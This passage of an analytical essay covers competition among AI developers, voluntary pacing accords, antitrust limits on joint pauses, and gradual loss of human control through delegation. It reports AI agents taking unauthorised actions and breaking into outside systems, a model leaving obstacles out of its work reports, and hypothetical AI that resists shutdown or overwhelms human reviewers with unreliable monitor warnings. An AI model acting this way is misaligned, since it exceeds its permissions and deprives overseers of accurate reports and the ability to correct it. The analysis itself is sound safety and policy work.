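Both companies came to favour a slower pace for the whole industry. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026) that developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators whatever its rivals did. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, agreed with Amodei and pledged to match that commitment. Employees of AI companies supported the same cause in a letter, "Pacing the Frontier".

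Fudenberg and Koh recommended evaluators of this kind, and it is encouraging that one company acted first and its closest rival followed within days. But admitting evaluators requires less sacrifice than Amodei's other proposals, and neither company promised to develop AI more slowly by any stated amount. If they ever agree on a pace, the evaluators could help enforce it.

Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, implied on 15 September that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, pointing out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. He may be right that companies will delay dangerous models without an agreement, as OpenAI did. But his position makes an agreement harder, because Anthropic's promise to match its rivals' precautions depends on what all those rivals do.

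Two weeks later, Meta joined Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI in signing a White House accord with President Trump. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee for each company. The accord includes more companies than the exchange between Amodei and Altman did, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. It also lacks the graduated penalties that Ostrom found in lasting agreements, so a company that broke it would mainly risk embarrassment.

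The United States and China have also started to talk. On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the American government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November. The channel could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack. Like the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, it requires neither side to give up much, and it does not limit what either may build.

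### Runaway agents and slow drift

The incidents of 2026 were much easier to recognise as failures than most proxy drift would be. When a lender's software wrongly turns down good applicants, for example, nobody may ever report it. Hugging Face, by contrast, knew that someone had attacked it. In Australia, an OpenAI agent researching health spending got into a government statistics service and then three other systems, and the prime minister discussed it publicly. Even so, Australian authorities complained that OpenAI took almost three months to tell them.

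Developers' safety policies mostly leave out slow harm. OpenAI's framework tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. In 2025 the company moved persuasion out of the framework because it did not fit these criteria, and said many of the problems persuasion poses needed society-wide solutions. Anthropic's policy likewise covers catastrophic risks and leaves other harms to separate rules. Either company could follow its policy perfectly without ever pausing in response to millions of users delegating decisions badly.

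The break-ins do resemble proxy drift, since in both a system can pursue a score in ways that people didn't intend. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded unauthorised real-world actions in 10 of 122 test runs with agents from OpenAI and Anthropic. Some of the tasks were difficult or impossible as set, and some agents looked for a way around the obstacle. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test that tempted models to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard task. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried this in 56 per cent of runs without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. So developers can make quick progress on this kind of failure once they can measure it.

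OpenAI was more tolerant of a less obvious fault. According to its safety document, GPT-6.2 Astra is more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles it met when it reports on its work. A user who judges the work by the report will therefore think it went better than it did, which is proxy drift on a small scale. Poor communication with users was one reason OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but it released GPT-6.2 Astra while still investigating the cause of the omissions. The newer model may communicate much better than the shelved one, but outsiders can't compare them.

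## Whether a concentrated AI market leaves room for caution

Only a handful of companies could have overtaken OpenAI during its 25 days without frontier training. With so few serious rivals, an AI developer might be able to be more cautious than a firm in a crowded market. In Chile, though, a single competitor was enough to make car-testing firms lenient, and each leading AI developer has several.

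### Slack and the quiet life

Suppose a service costs $95 to supply, and human checks would add $3. If many sellers compete, the price may fall to $96, and a seller that pays for the checks loses $2 on every sale. With only a few sellers, the price may stay at $110, and the same seller still earns $12 per sale. The checks cost $3 in both markets, but the higher price lets the seller survive the expense. This weakens the second premise of the argument from competition but not the first.

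Economists have long suspected that sellers with few rivals don't maximize profit. John Hicks wrote in 1935 that "the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life". In 1966 Harvey Leibenstein collected evidence that many firms get far less than they could from the same workers and machines, and argued that people ease off when competition is light because pressure is unpleasant. One of his cases was a pair of Egyptian oil refineries less than half a mile apart. For years, one had produced almost twice as much per worker as the other. George Stigler later objected that such firms waste nothing, since their people are choosing ease over output. The dispute hardly matters for AI, because on either account a manager facing little competition can give up some output to keep human checks.

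Managers who have slack may or may not use it for caution. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, studied what managers did when state laws against hostile takeovers gave them more freedom in the 1980s. A company can incorporate outside the state where it operates, so two factories in the same state and industry can have owners under different laws. This let them separate the effect of the laws from that of the local economy.

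Managers with more protection from takeovers paid higher wages, especially to white-collar staff. They closed fewer old plants but also opened fewer new ones, and productivity and profits fell. A developer run like this might be slow to train its next model. But these managers used their freedom to benefit their staff and make their own lives more comfortable, and nothing in the result suggests that they would use it to help strangers. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so he doesn't have to fear a takeover, yet he saw no need for the industry to slow down.

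The study also tests the effect of protection from takeovers, which is different from having few competitors. Law professors Emiliano Catan and Marcel Kahan have since argued that the anti-takeover laws changed little, because companies could already block hostile bids in other ways.

### Why close rivals may race harder

A few sellers can also compete more fiercely than many. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, modelled industries in which one firm can be ahead of another or level with it. A firm's incentive to innovate is the extra profit it would gain by doing so. In the illustration below, a leader earns 50 and a laggard earns nothing. Two level firms each earn 20 if competition between them is mild and 5 if it is fierce.

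| | Mild competition | Fierce competition |
|---|---|---|
| Gain to a level firm from pulling ahead | 50 − 20 = 30 | 50 − 5 = 45 |
| Gain to a laggard from drawing level | 20 − 0 = 20 | 5 − 0 = 5 |

More competition gives firms with level technology more reason to innovate, because getting ahead lets them escape low profits. It discourages laggards, who would earn little even if they caught up. As competition increases, level firms also stay level for less time before one gets ahead, so more of the industry consists of leaders and discouraged laggards. Innovation across the industry therefore rises at first and then falls, in an inverted U. Aghion and colleagues found this shape in the patents of British firms. Aamir Hashmi later found a slightly negative relation in American data, so the curve may not hold everywhere.

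For AI, the first row of the table matters more than the curve. Two developers with nearly equal models and thin profits have a strong reason to race, even if they have few other competitors. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, extra teams usually raised the risk, but the most dangerous races were still the close ones. Faster innovation means less caution when the quickest way to get ahead is to skip checks, but it need not otherwise.

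### Who sells frontier AI

Ramp, which issues corporate cards, can see which AI companies its American customers pay. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that 44.8 per cent of them paid Anthropic in October 2026 and 40.6 per cent paid OpenAI. Only 6.3 per cent paid SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, but that was up 2.2 points in a month. Many firms pay more than one supplier, so these figures aren't market shares. Ramp's customers are also more likely to use AI than most businesses. Nearly 57 per cent of them pay for it, while at most a fifth of all American businesses told the Census Bureau in the previous winter and spring that they used it. Card payments probably understate Google's position, since it sells much of its AI as part of other subscriptions.

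Even so, business customers seem to depend mainly on two developers. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) explains why the number might stay small. Training a leading model is very expensive, while answering one more request is cheap, so the market tends towards natural monopoly, in which a single seller could serve everyone at the lowest cost. If training costs $10 billion, each unit of use costs $1 and customers want 10 billion units, one seller can break even at $2 a unit, while four sellers with equal shares would each have to charge $5 to break even.

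The same costs can also leave a small group of sellers with no slack. Once all four have trained their models, each would rather accept any price above $1 than lose the customer, so they may undercut each other until none recovers the cost of training. In a later article, Korinek and Vipra described competition between the leading developers as fierce, although they still expected economies of scale to favour concentration.

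Prices have moved as they would under strong competition. The average price that Ramp's customers paid per million tokens fell by 21 per cent in a month, Kharazian reports. Long contracts could protect developers from falling prices, but Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* cites businesses that say these contracts bind customers loosely and often include discounts.

Models also don't stay in front for long. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into one index of capability. GPT-4 led this index for about a year. Between February 2024 and June 2026 the lead then changed 17 times, and the median model held it for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. In some of these changes, a company overtook its own earlier model. Globaia, using the same index over a longer period, counts only 12 changes between companies, so at least five of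 the 17 were probably of this kind. Even so, a new company takes the lead every few months.

Developers of closed models also face competition from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones on Epoch AI's index. If a leading developer stopped improving its models for four months, its customers could get something similar for little more than the cost of running it.

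The two leading sellers have no profits, which ought to be the most direct measure of slack. Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026) relays Financial Times figures of about $13.5 billion for OpenAI's latest quarterly operating loss and $567 million for Anthropic's. OpenAI's loss equals nearly two fifths of the revenue it expects for all of 2026. OpenAI was also struggling to raise $20 billion, after first seeking $30 billion at a higher valuation, while Anthropic had just listed its shares in the largest stock market flotation on record.

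Investors' money can take the place of profit for a while. OpenAI paused twice while losing billions, and Alphabet and Meta can pay for AI out of advertising revenue. But investors usually expect growth, and a developer that must soon raise more money has a reason not to fall behind. Aghion and colleagues predict that pressure from debt can make firms innovate more, particularly where competition is otherwise weak.

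Some of the industry's slack may be with its suppliers. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company makes most advanced chips, and ASML has a near-total monopoly on the machines needed to make them, but their profits give OpenAI no room for caution. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies to this supply chain Carl Shapiro's warning that concentration is not a reliable measure of market power. The warning also fits the frontier developers well, because on current evidence their market is concentrated but leaves most of them little slack. That could change if one developer pulled well ahead, or if investors stopped funding the weaker ones.

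### One limit for every user

Weak competition among AI developers would not protect the firms that use their models from competition in their own markets. Banks would still have to compete with other banks, and retailers with other retailers, however much Anthropic earned. If one bank cut its costs by delegating lending decisions to AI, the profits of the developer supplying both banks would not help a more cautious rival compete.

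A small number of suppliers could also help by imposing the same limit on all their users. In the earlier example, caution cost a lender $3 million a year because its rivals were delegating. If every supplier's terms required a person to decide each refusal, the rivals would have to pay for human checks too, and most of that disadvantage would disappear. Only the suppliers would have to agree, and Olson thought such small groups could succeed.

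The supplier would still have to find out whether users were obeying. It can see the requests a bank sends but not whether a loan officer reads the answers. Crude checks might catch the worst cases, such as a bank with ten loan officers that sent 20,000 refusals in an eight-hour day, which would leave the officers about 14 seconds for each refusal. But a bank could hide this by spreading its requests across several suppliers.

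Open-weight models are a bigger problem. If they are four months behind, a limit on the leading closed models can restrict users only in tasks that need those four months of progress. Lenders were using software to score applicants long before ChatGPT, so a bank that disliked the limit could probably do without the newest model. A supplier's limit should therefore work best on tasks that only the strongest models can do, until open-weight models catch up.

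Suppliers also earn more when their users delegate more. Freedom Bunker reports from Anthropic's prospectus that about 80 per cent of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from metered use. Much of the hoped-for growth depends on agents that work around the clock without waiting for people. Ramp's economists looked for such agents by comparing use across the week. Sunday's share of business token use had fallen from 9.8 to 6.3 per cent in a year, which is about Sunday's share of card payments, and they concluded that employees still start and supervise most AI work. This is weak evidence about delegation, since software that decides loan applications would also be used less when few people apply. But if investors are waiting for autonomous agents, a developer that required human checks would limit the sales it most needs.

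Large customers can also resist a limit. One per cent of businesses account for 80 per cent of the spending on OpenAI and Anthropic that Ramp tracks. According to Freedom Bunker's *1% Of Companies Account For 80% Of OpenAI And Anthropic Spending* (2026), citing Reuters, two customers provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. A customer that large can ask for an exception and threaten to leave, as the Pentagon did.

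Suppliers have cooperated when it suited them commercially. In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information to stop Chinese competitors from training on output from the three companies' models, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). If they succeed, open-weight models may fall further behind, which would make any limit the three companies adopted harder to escape and each company harder to replace.

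### How competition law treats an agreement

American competition law makes it risky for AI developers to agree to limit development. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most such agreements by the "rule of reason", which weighs benefits to competition against harms. But courts condemn a few kinds "per se", without hearing any justification, including agreements between competitors to produce less.

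A joint pause could look very much like an agreement to produce less. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that even under the rule of reason a court might not accept safety as a defence. In 1978 an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court by arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous work. The Court called this defence "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

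The features that make an agreement hold also increase its legal risk. Felstead points out that a plaintiff would use written commitments, duties to notify, checks and consequences for cheating to prove that an illegal agreement existed. The judgements in the table are rough, and most of those about legal risk follow Felstead.

| Arrangement | Legal risk | How well it would hold |
|---|---|---|
| One developer pauses alone | Low | Poorly, if rivals carry on |
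| Developers watch and match each other without agreeing | Fairly low | Depends on what each can see |
| Each developer hires the same auditor, which can trigger pauses | Moderate | Fairly well |
| Developers sign an agreement with checks and penalties | High | Well |
| A law requires developers to stop at set thresholds | Low | Well at home, not abroad |

A small market helps most with the second row. The Supreme Court has held that competitors do not break the law by anticipating and matching each other's prices without an agreement. By the same reasoning, Anthropic could probably lawfully pause because it saw OpenAI pausing. With four developers, each can watch the other three, which would be impossible among thousands of lenders. Public statements can still lead to lawsuits. Six days after Dario Amodei's essay in September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI,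 SpaceXAI and Google. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports their claim that the companies had agreed to slow down, a claim based largely on the companies' leaders endorsing the essay the same day. No court has yet decided whether those endorsements amounted to an agreement.

David Lawrence, a former policy director at the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks the law is less hostile. He argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe ultimately increase output. Competition law can also protect caution. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports that the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion because, after working together on cleaner exhausts, they agreed not to do better than the legal minimum. AI developers that secretly agreed not to improve their safeguards could face the same charge.

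Amodei asked the American government for a narrow waiver covering some safety conversations, while OpenAI said that its existing talks with Anthropic and Google needed none. Both may be right, because talks about safety methods carry much less legal risk than an agreement on the pace of development. Under a 2014 policy statement, companies can usually share technical information about cyber threats. Two senators have proposed similar protection for information about biological threats and loss of control over AI, and Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* reports that the proposal has gone into a defence bill. As described, the proposal would let developers warn each other but not agree to stop.

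Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption and preferred official guidance. Developers currently have little such guidance. The government withdrew its general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. It later asked for comments on new ones but had not issued them by the autumn. A 1980s law on joint research offers some protection, but as Felstead explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026), it excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution would be a law that requires developers to stop at certain thresholds, because developers would not be conspiring if they stopped to obey it.

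### The price of relying on a few companies

Relying on concentration to make AI safer means accepting that a few companies will hold a great deal of power. Customers would also pay higher prices to give those companies room for caution. If customers spent $100 billion a year on AI and weak competition had raised prices by 25%, $20 billion of that spending would be extra profit, and nothing would oblige the companies to spend any of it on caution.

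A developer could also use safety rules against its competitors. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* observes that a company which helps set a safety threshold influences when a rival's model can go on sale. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, suspects a similar motive and said that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption were "asking for barriers to entry", according to The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Aidan Gomez, a founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected that a few firms with shared commercial interests should not write the rules. The danger he describes is no less real because he has commercial reasons for raising it.

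Applying one limit to all users also means that any mistake in it affects them all. If the suppliers chose a bad test of what counts as human review, every bank would optimise for the same faulty proxy, and there would be no bank with a different practice to compare them with. Suppliers that can require human checks can also drop that requirement, perhaps under pressure from a government or a large customer.

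A legislature could decide which decisions need a person and make the few developers enforce this on their users. The developers would not choose the limit themselves, which would also avoid most of the problem with competition law. The Chilean government does something similar when it sets rules for its testing firms, and it can give a firm's concession to someone else. Replacing a frontier developer that broke the rules would be much harder, especially if banks, hospitals and the armed forces all depended on its models.

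## Whether the harm shows before delegation is hard to reverse

A government can replace a frontier developer only while hospitals, banks and armed forces could manage without its models. An agreement between rivals to delegate less has a similar deadline, because it has to take effect before lock-in:

date people recognise the harm + time to agree + time to act < date of lock-in

Suppose AI systems make 5 per cent of a country's key decisions, such as who gets a loan or a hospital bed, and lock-in comes when they make 60 per cent. If their share doubles every two years, this twelvefold increase takes 2 × log₂ 12, or about 7.2 years. If people recognise the harm in year 4 and need five years to agree and act, they finish in year 9, nearly two years too late. If the share doubles every four years instead, lock-in comes after about 14.3 years, and they finish about five years before it.

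That second result is probably too hopeful, because people may not notice the harm until there is enough of it. In the fast case, AI settles 20 per cent of key decisions by year 4. If people recognise the harm only at that level, the slower country recognises it in year 8 and finishes responding in year 13, little more than a year before delegation becomes hard to reverse. On these assumptions, people act in time only if AI's share of key decisions takes longer than about 3.2 years to double.

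A temporary slowdown can make up for a late start. If the fast country lengthened the doubling time to four years as soon as it recognised the harm, lock-in would move from year 7.2 to about year 10.3, so an agreement in year 9 would be in time.

Real delegation won't follow such a smooth curve, and lock-in depends on how hard delegation is to reverse, not on a fixed percentage. Estimates of the time available also vary widely. In *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, Christiano guesses that the world would take between 3 and 30 years to get from "kind of weird" to the singularity, meaning runaway technological progress. He thinks the story is much less frightening if progress is much slower, because people would have time to solve the problems. If people needed 5 years to agree and act, 3 years would be too few, but 30 might be plenty.

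Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, simulates institutions that lose the ability to challenge AI decisions as they rely on AI more. They lose it beyond recovery within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with standard safeguards. Ten extra years could be enough to negotiate something stronger, though Sahoo counts the safeguards as a failure because they only delay the outcome. The timings come from the simulation's assumptions, so they illustrate a threshold rather than predict one.

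### Clarke's five mechanisms

In 2020, Clarke described five mechanisms that could keep AI systems in charge even after some people had seen the harm.

1. **Short-term incentives and collective action.** A police chief who knows that crime-prediction software is biased may keep using it, because dropping it could raise recorded crime and damage the chief's career.
2. **Regulatory capture.** People who profit from AI lobby against limits on it. Clarke's example is Facebook, which spent $17 million lobbying the American government in 2019, when regulators were considering new rules.
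3. **Genuine ambiguity.** Reasonable people disagree about whether the new situation is bad, since everything that is easy to measure is improving.
4. **Dependency and deskilling.** Society can no longer run without the systems, and people lose the skills they would need to replace them. If researchers found that electricity would make the distant future worse, Clarke doubts that anyone would give it up.
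5. **Opposition.** The AI systems themselves obstruct attempts to take decisions back.

Clarke expects incentives, lobbying and ambiguity to delay a response, while dependency and opposition make the loss permanent. His main example of delay is climate change. Power companies kept burning fossil fuels because stopping alone would have ruined them, and five oil companies have spent €251 million lobbying the European Union since 2010. But the permanent damage in that case comes from physics rather than dependence on coal.

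Clarke's example of dependency is the origin of farming. Early farmers may have been less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but there were soon too many of them to live by hunting, and they had probably forgotten how.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, commented that dependency and opposition are the main reasons he expects lock-in. If he is right, much depends on whether AI systems will resist correction. Clarke describes a mild and a severe form of this resistance. In the mild form, an AI police service that has to minimise the day's complaints gives better protection to people who don't complain. This hides the evidence that would lead someone to change the system, even though the system has no plan to keep its position. In the severe form, a system that can plan far ahead works to prevent its own shutdown because a shutdown would lower its score. It might divide its critics or cut the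 funding for research into better systems.

The severe form is effectively influence-seeking, since the system acts to keep its power. Without it, delegation would have to become permanent mainly through dependency, which people have more control over. A hospital can pay to keep staff who can work without the software, much as it pays for a backup generator. But this costs money, so a private hospital may stop if its competitors do. Vanessa Kosoy, another AI researcher, also doubted that AI would stay narrow enough to avoid the severe form, because companies and armies have a lot to gain from systems that plan ahead.

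### Why drift may stay hidden

AI systems are improving the figures that people would normally check. A fall in complaints can mean that the police are doing better or that citizens are afraid to complain. The gap between recorded and real crime under CompStat became known partly because officers told interviewers about it.

Clarke worried that it would be harder to catch AI systems tampering with a measure. Shah replied that machine learning systems are easier to inspect than people. He also expected that AI would replace individual workers, rather than whole institutions, while people could still prevent the failure. Another reader pointed out that you can ask a newspaper editor why a story is on the front page, but it is much harder to find out why Facebook's software showed someone a post. Today's language models can answer such questions, although their answers may leave things out,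 as GPT-6.2 Astra's reports on its own work do.

In Christiano's 2021 story, people train AI watchdogs to look for trouble, and for a time the warnings lead to real improvements. Later, nobody can tell a sound warning from a false one. Some AI auditors always find that everything is fine, while more sceptical ones always find a problem they can't explain in terms people understand.

Suppose the watchdogs examine 1,000 plans a year, of which 10 are dangerous. If they flag nine of the dangerous plans and 5 per cent of the harmless ones, they issue about 59 warnings, and people can investigate them all. About 15 per cent of those warnings are correct. If the plans become so complicated that the watchdogs still flag the nine dangerous plans but also flag half of the harmless ones, they issue about 500 warnings, of which fewer than 2 per cent are correct. People then have a good reason to stop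 reading the warnings, including the nine correct ones.

Successful repairs can also prevent alarm. *What failure looks like* suggests that if people are good at "nipping small failures in the bud", they may never get a medium-sized warning. Christiano makes this point about influence-seeking systems, but it can apply to ordinary proxy drift too. A bank that compensates every customer who complains about its lending software will soon have fewer complaints, even though the software still optimizes for the same target.

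Small failures are still worth fixing. Aviation became safer partly because pilots report minor mistakes and airlines correct them. Repairs are misleading only when they remove the symptom and leave the cause, so investigators need to check whether a series of small failures came from the same target.

Rapid change makes people more likely to notice a problem but leaves them less time to fix it. Clarke thinks governments would have been more likely to act on climate change if its effects had appeared faster. He is very unsure whether being easier to notice would outweigh the lost time in the case of AI, but leans towards thinking that faster change is worse, because institutions move slowly even when alarmed.

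### Reasons to expect people to notice

People often notice a bad target immediately. In the early 1950s the mathematician George Dantzig, who had invented a method for solving large optimisation problems, used a computer to plan his own diet. The first solution included 500 gallons of vinegar. After he removed vinegar, the next solution included 200 bouillon cubes a day. Dantzig corrected the problem a few more times and then gave up on the computer's diet.

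Dantzig was in no danger, because the computer only gave advice and its mistakes were absurd. Software that grants loans acts before anyone has looked at each decision, and a slightly unfair set of refusals doesn't look absurd. So his experience is reassuring about crude errors in systems that advise people, but much less so about subtle errors in systems with the authority to act.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson argues that people can deal with gradual harm as it emerges, because they will understand it much better once it has begun and may have powerful AI to help them. If everyone is losing power, everyone will have a strong reason to act. With an AI takeover or a coup, by contrast, it may be too late to respond once the danger is apparent. Davidson therefore suggests leaving most work on gradual disempowerment for later.

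This is reasonable advice if delegation grows slowly, but in the example with a two-year doubling time, people who began in year 4 were too late. It also assumes people will want to know, but in Davidson's own version of the opposing case, most choose AI that plays down the danger.

Davidson adds that people manipulated by AI will visibly do badly, and that others will copy those who are flourishing instead. That could work when someone spends all day on an addictive app, since friends and family can see the effect. It wouldn't help applicants who never learn that software wrongly refused them a loan. Davidson also warns that if AI is well aligned, refusing to delegate decisions to it could be a grave mistake. People therefore have to distinguish harmful delegation from useful delegation, which takes longer than noticing that delegation has increased.

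Other critics doubt that the dangerous period would last long. In the comments on Christiano's 2019 essay, Shulman argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and to undo problems such as Facebook's pursuit of clicks. If they had lost the power to do that, they would soon lose nearly everything. Shah similarly expected AI to improve human reasoning, which might solve the problem by default. One reader replied to Shulman that imperfect AI might pursue the wrong goal when asked to fix alignment. Shulman's plan would be most plausible if people could check the AI's solutions, but then supervising AI would have been fairly easy anyway.

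Tobias Baumann, who studies the risks of extreme future suffering, objected that organisations have always pursued what is easy to measure, and that AI might make this better or worse. Christiano agreed that advanced AI need not have this weakness, but he was describing what he thought was most likely to go wrong with the machine learning methods of the time.

In past cases, recognising a harm and agreeing on a response took years. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol 13 years after the first warning about CFCs. Europeans gained a right to a feed without profiling only in 2023, five years after Facebook changed its ranking to favour comments and shares. Five years to agree and act is therefore not a pessimistic assumption, but companies can respond to an obvious emergency far faster, as OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show.

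### What happens to skills after AI use

If people keep their skills while AI does the work, delegation stays easy to reverse for longer. The best-known evidence that they lose those skills comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres. The study compared 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after their centres introduced it. The share in which the doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent.

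If AI caused this, it happened remarkably quickly. But *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists several objections. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and the study didn't report how long doctors spent looking. Neither the number of adenomas per colonoscopy nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, which would be surprising if the doctors had lost skill.

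A Norwegian trial tested the same question more directly by taking the AI away after doctors had used it. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after AI use, and counted the procedures in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

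| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found that these doctors were about as skilled after they stopped using it as before they started. The experienced doctors barely changed.

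The trial is reassuring but small. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a fall from 28 to roughly 23 per cent, which would be a serious loss. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies after the AI was removed. The trial also had no comparison group that never used AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies, but it studied only six.

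Experiments outside medicine have found clearer losses, mostly over very short periods. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave some participants an AI assistant for a series of fraction problems and then removed it without warning. They got 57 per cent of the last three problems right, compared with 74 per cent for participants who never had the assistant. They also skipped more problems.

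Some of that gap may have come from how the researchers screened participants. They had excluded people who couldn't solve the early problems, but weak participants in the AI group could pass by copying the AI's answers. A second experiment tested everyone without AI first, and the gap shrank to 71 against 77 per cent. In that experiment, participants who mostly asked for answers got 65 per cent right at the end, while those who asked for hints got 76 per cent. People chose for themselves how to use the AI, so their choice may not explain the whole difference.

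These sessions lasted about 15 minutes and pay didn't depend on correct answers, so participants may have stopped trying when the help disappeared rather than lost an ability. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar pattern with logic puzzles. When help cost less, people asked for it more, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. How much they reasoned for themselves mattered more than how often they asked. Falling AI prices could therefore weaken skills, but software that makes people try first or gives only part of the answer might prevent much of this.

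The greater danger may be to people who have yet to learn a skill. *Brainrot* (2026) describes a study by Shen and Tamkin of 52 novice software engineers. Those with AI understood the code less well, were worse at finding faults in it, and didn't finish significantly faster. In a trial of almost 1,000 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, those with AI did better on unfamiliar data science tasks, but that doesn't show they could later do the tasks alone.

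A profession that stops training beginners loses its skills slowly at first. If careers last 30 years and retirements are evenly spread, about three quarters of the people who can work without AI will still be working after seven years. Retirement alone would therefore not cause lock-in as early as in the fast example. But replacing the people who retire could be very slow. Training a specialist doctor, for example, takes a decade or more, and that time would have to be added to the time needed to act.

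### Organisations that took decisions back

Firms have sometimes reversed automation quickly. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it was cutting 45 customer service jobs because an AI voice system had reduced call numbers. The staff union said calls were increasing. The bank apologised in August and offered the workers their jobs back.

The Swedish payments company Klarna took longer. In February 2024 it said that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. By May 2025 its chief executive said that focusing too much on costs had lowered quality, and Klarna was recruiting people again, though it kept the AI for most enquiries. In both cases the harm fell on customers or staff whom the company needed, and the company could easily find people who knew how to do the work.

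An older case shows how long a reversal can take when the harm falls on people with little power. In 2016 the Australian government automated its search for overpaid welfare benefits, in a scheme later known as Robodebt. The software spread each person's annual income evenly over the year and flagged a possible debt whenever the result didn't match the fortnightly income they had reported. This method was badly wrong for people with irregular work. Staff had previously carried out about 20,000 reviews a year, and the new system could start that many in a week.

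Newspapers were reporting false debts from Australia's Robodebt scheme within months, but the government stopped relying on its method of calculating debts only in November 2019, nearly three years later. It then had to refund more than A$700 million. Robodebt used simple arithmetic rather than AI, and the welfare office had no competitors. The delay happened because officials and ministers defended a scheme that promised large savings, so even a government that can reverse delegation on its own may be slow to do it.

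### Warning signs

Robodebt's victims could at least see the letters demanding money. To find less visible harm, people need measures that nobody is rewarded for improving. Surveys that ask a random sample of people whether they have been victims of crime can show when police figures have fallen because fewer people are reporting crimes. A lender could similarly approve a small random sample of the applicants its software rejects. If far more of them repay than the software predicted, the lender is turning away good customers. The lender would lose money on some of these loans, so it may not run the test unless a regulator insists.

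Dependence is easier to measure than harm. A hospital can switch off its AI for a day under controlled conditions and record how many patients it treats and how many mistakes it makes. If the results of this test get worse each year, reversal is becoming harder, even if nobody yet agrees that the AI is doing harm. The hospital can also count how many trainees still learn to work without it. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, people were reviewing a shrinking share of code changes, which is the kind of trend that managers could notice years before delegation becomes hard to reverse.
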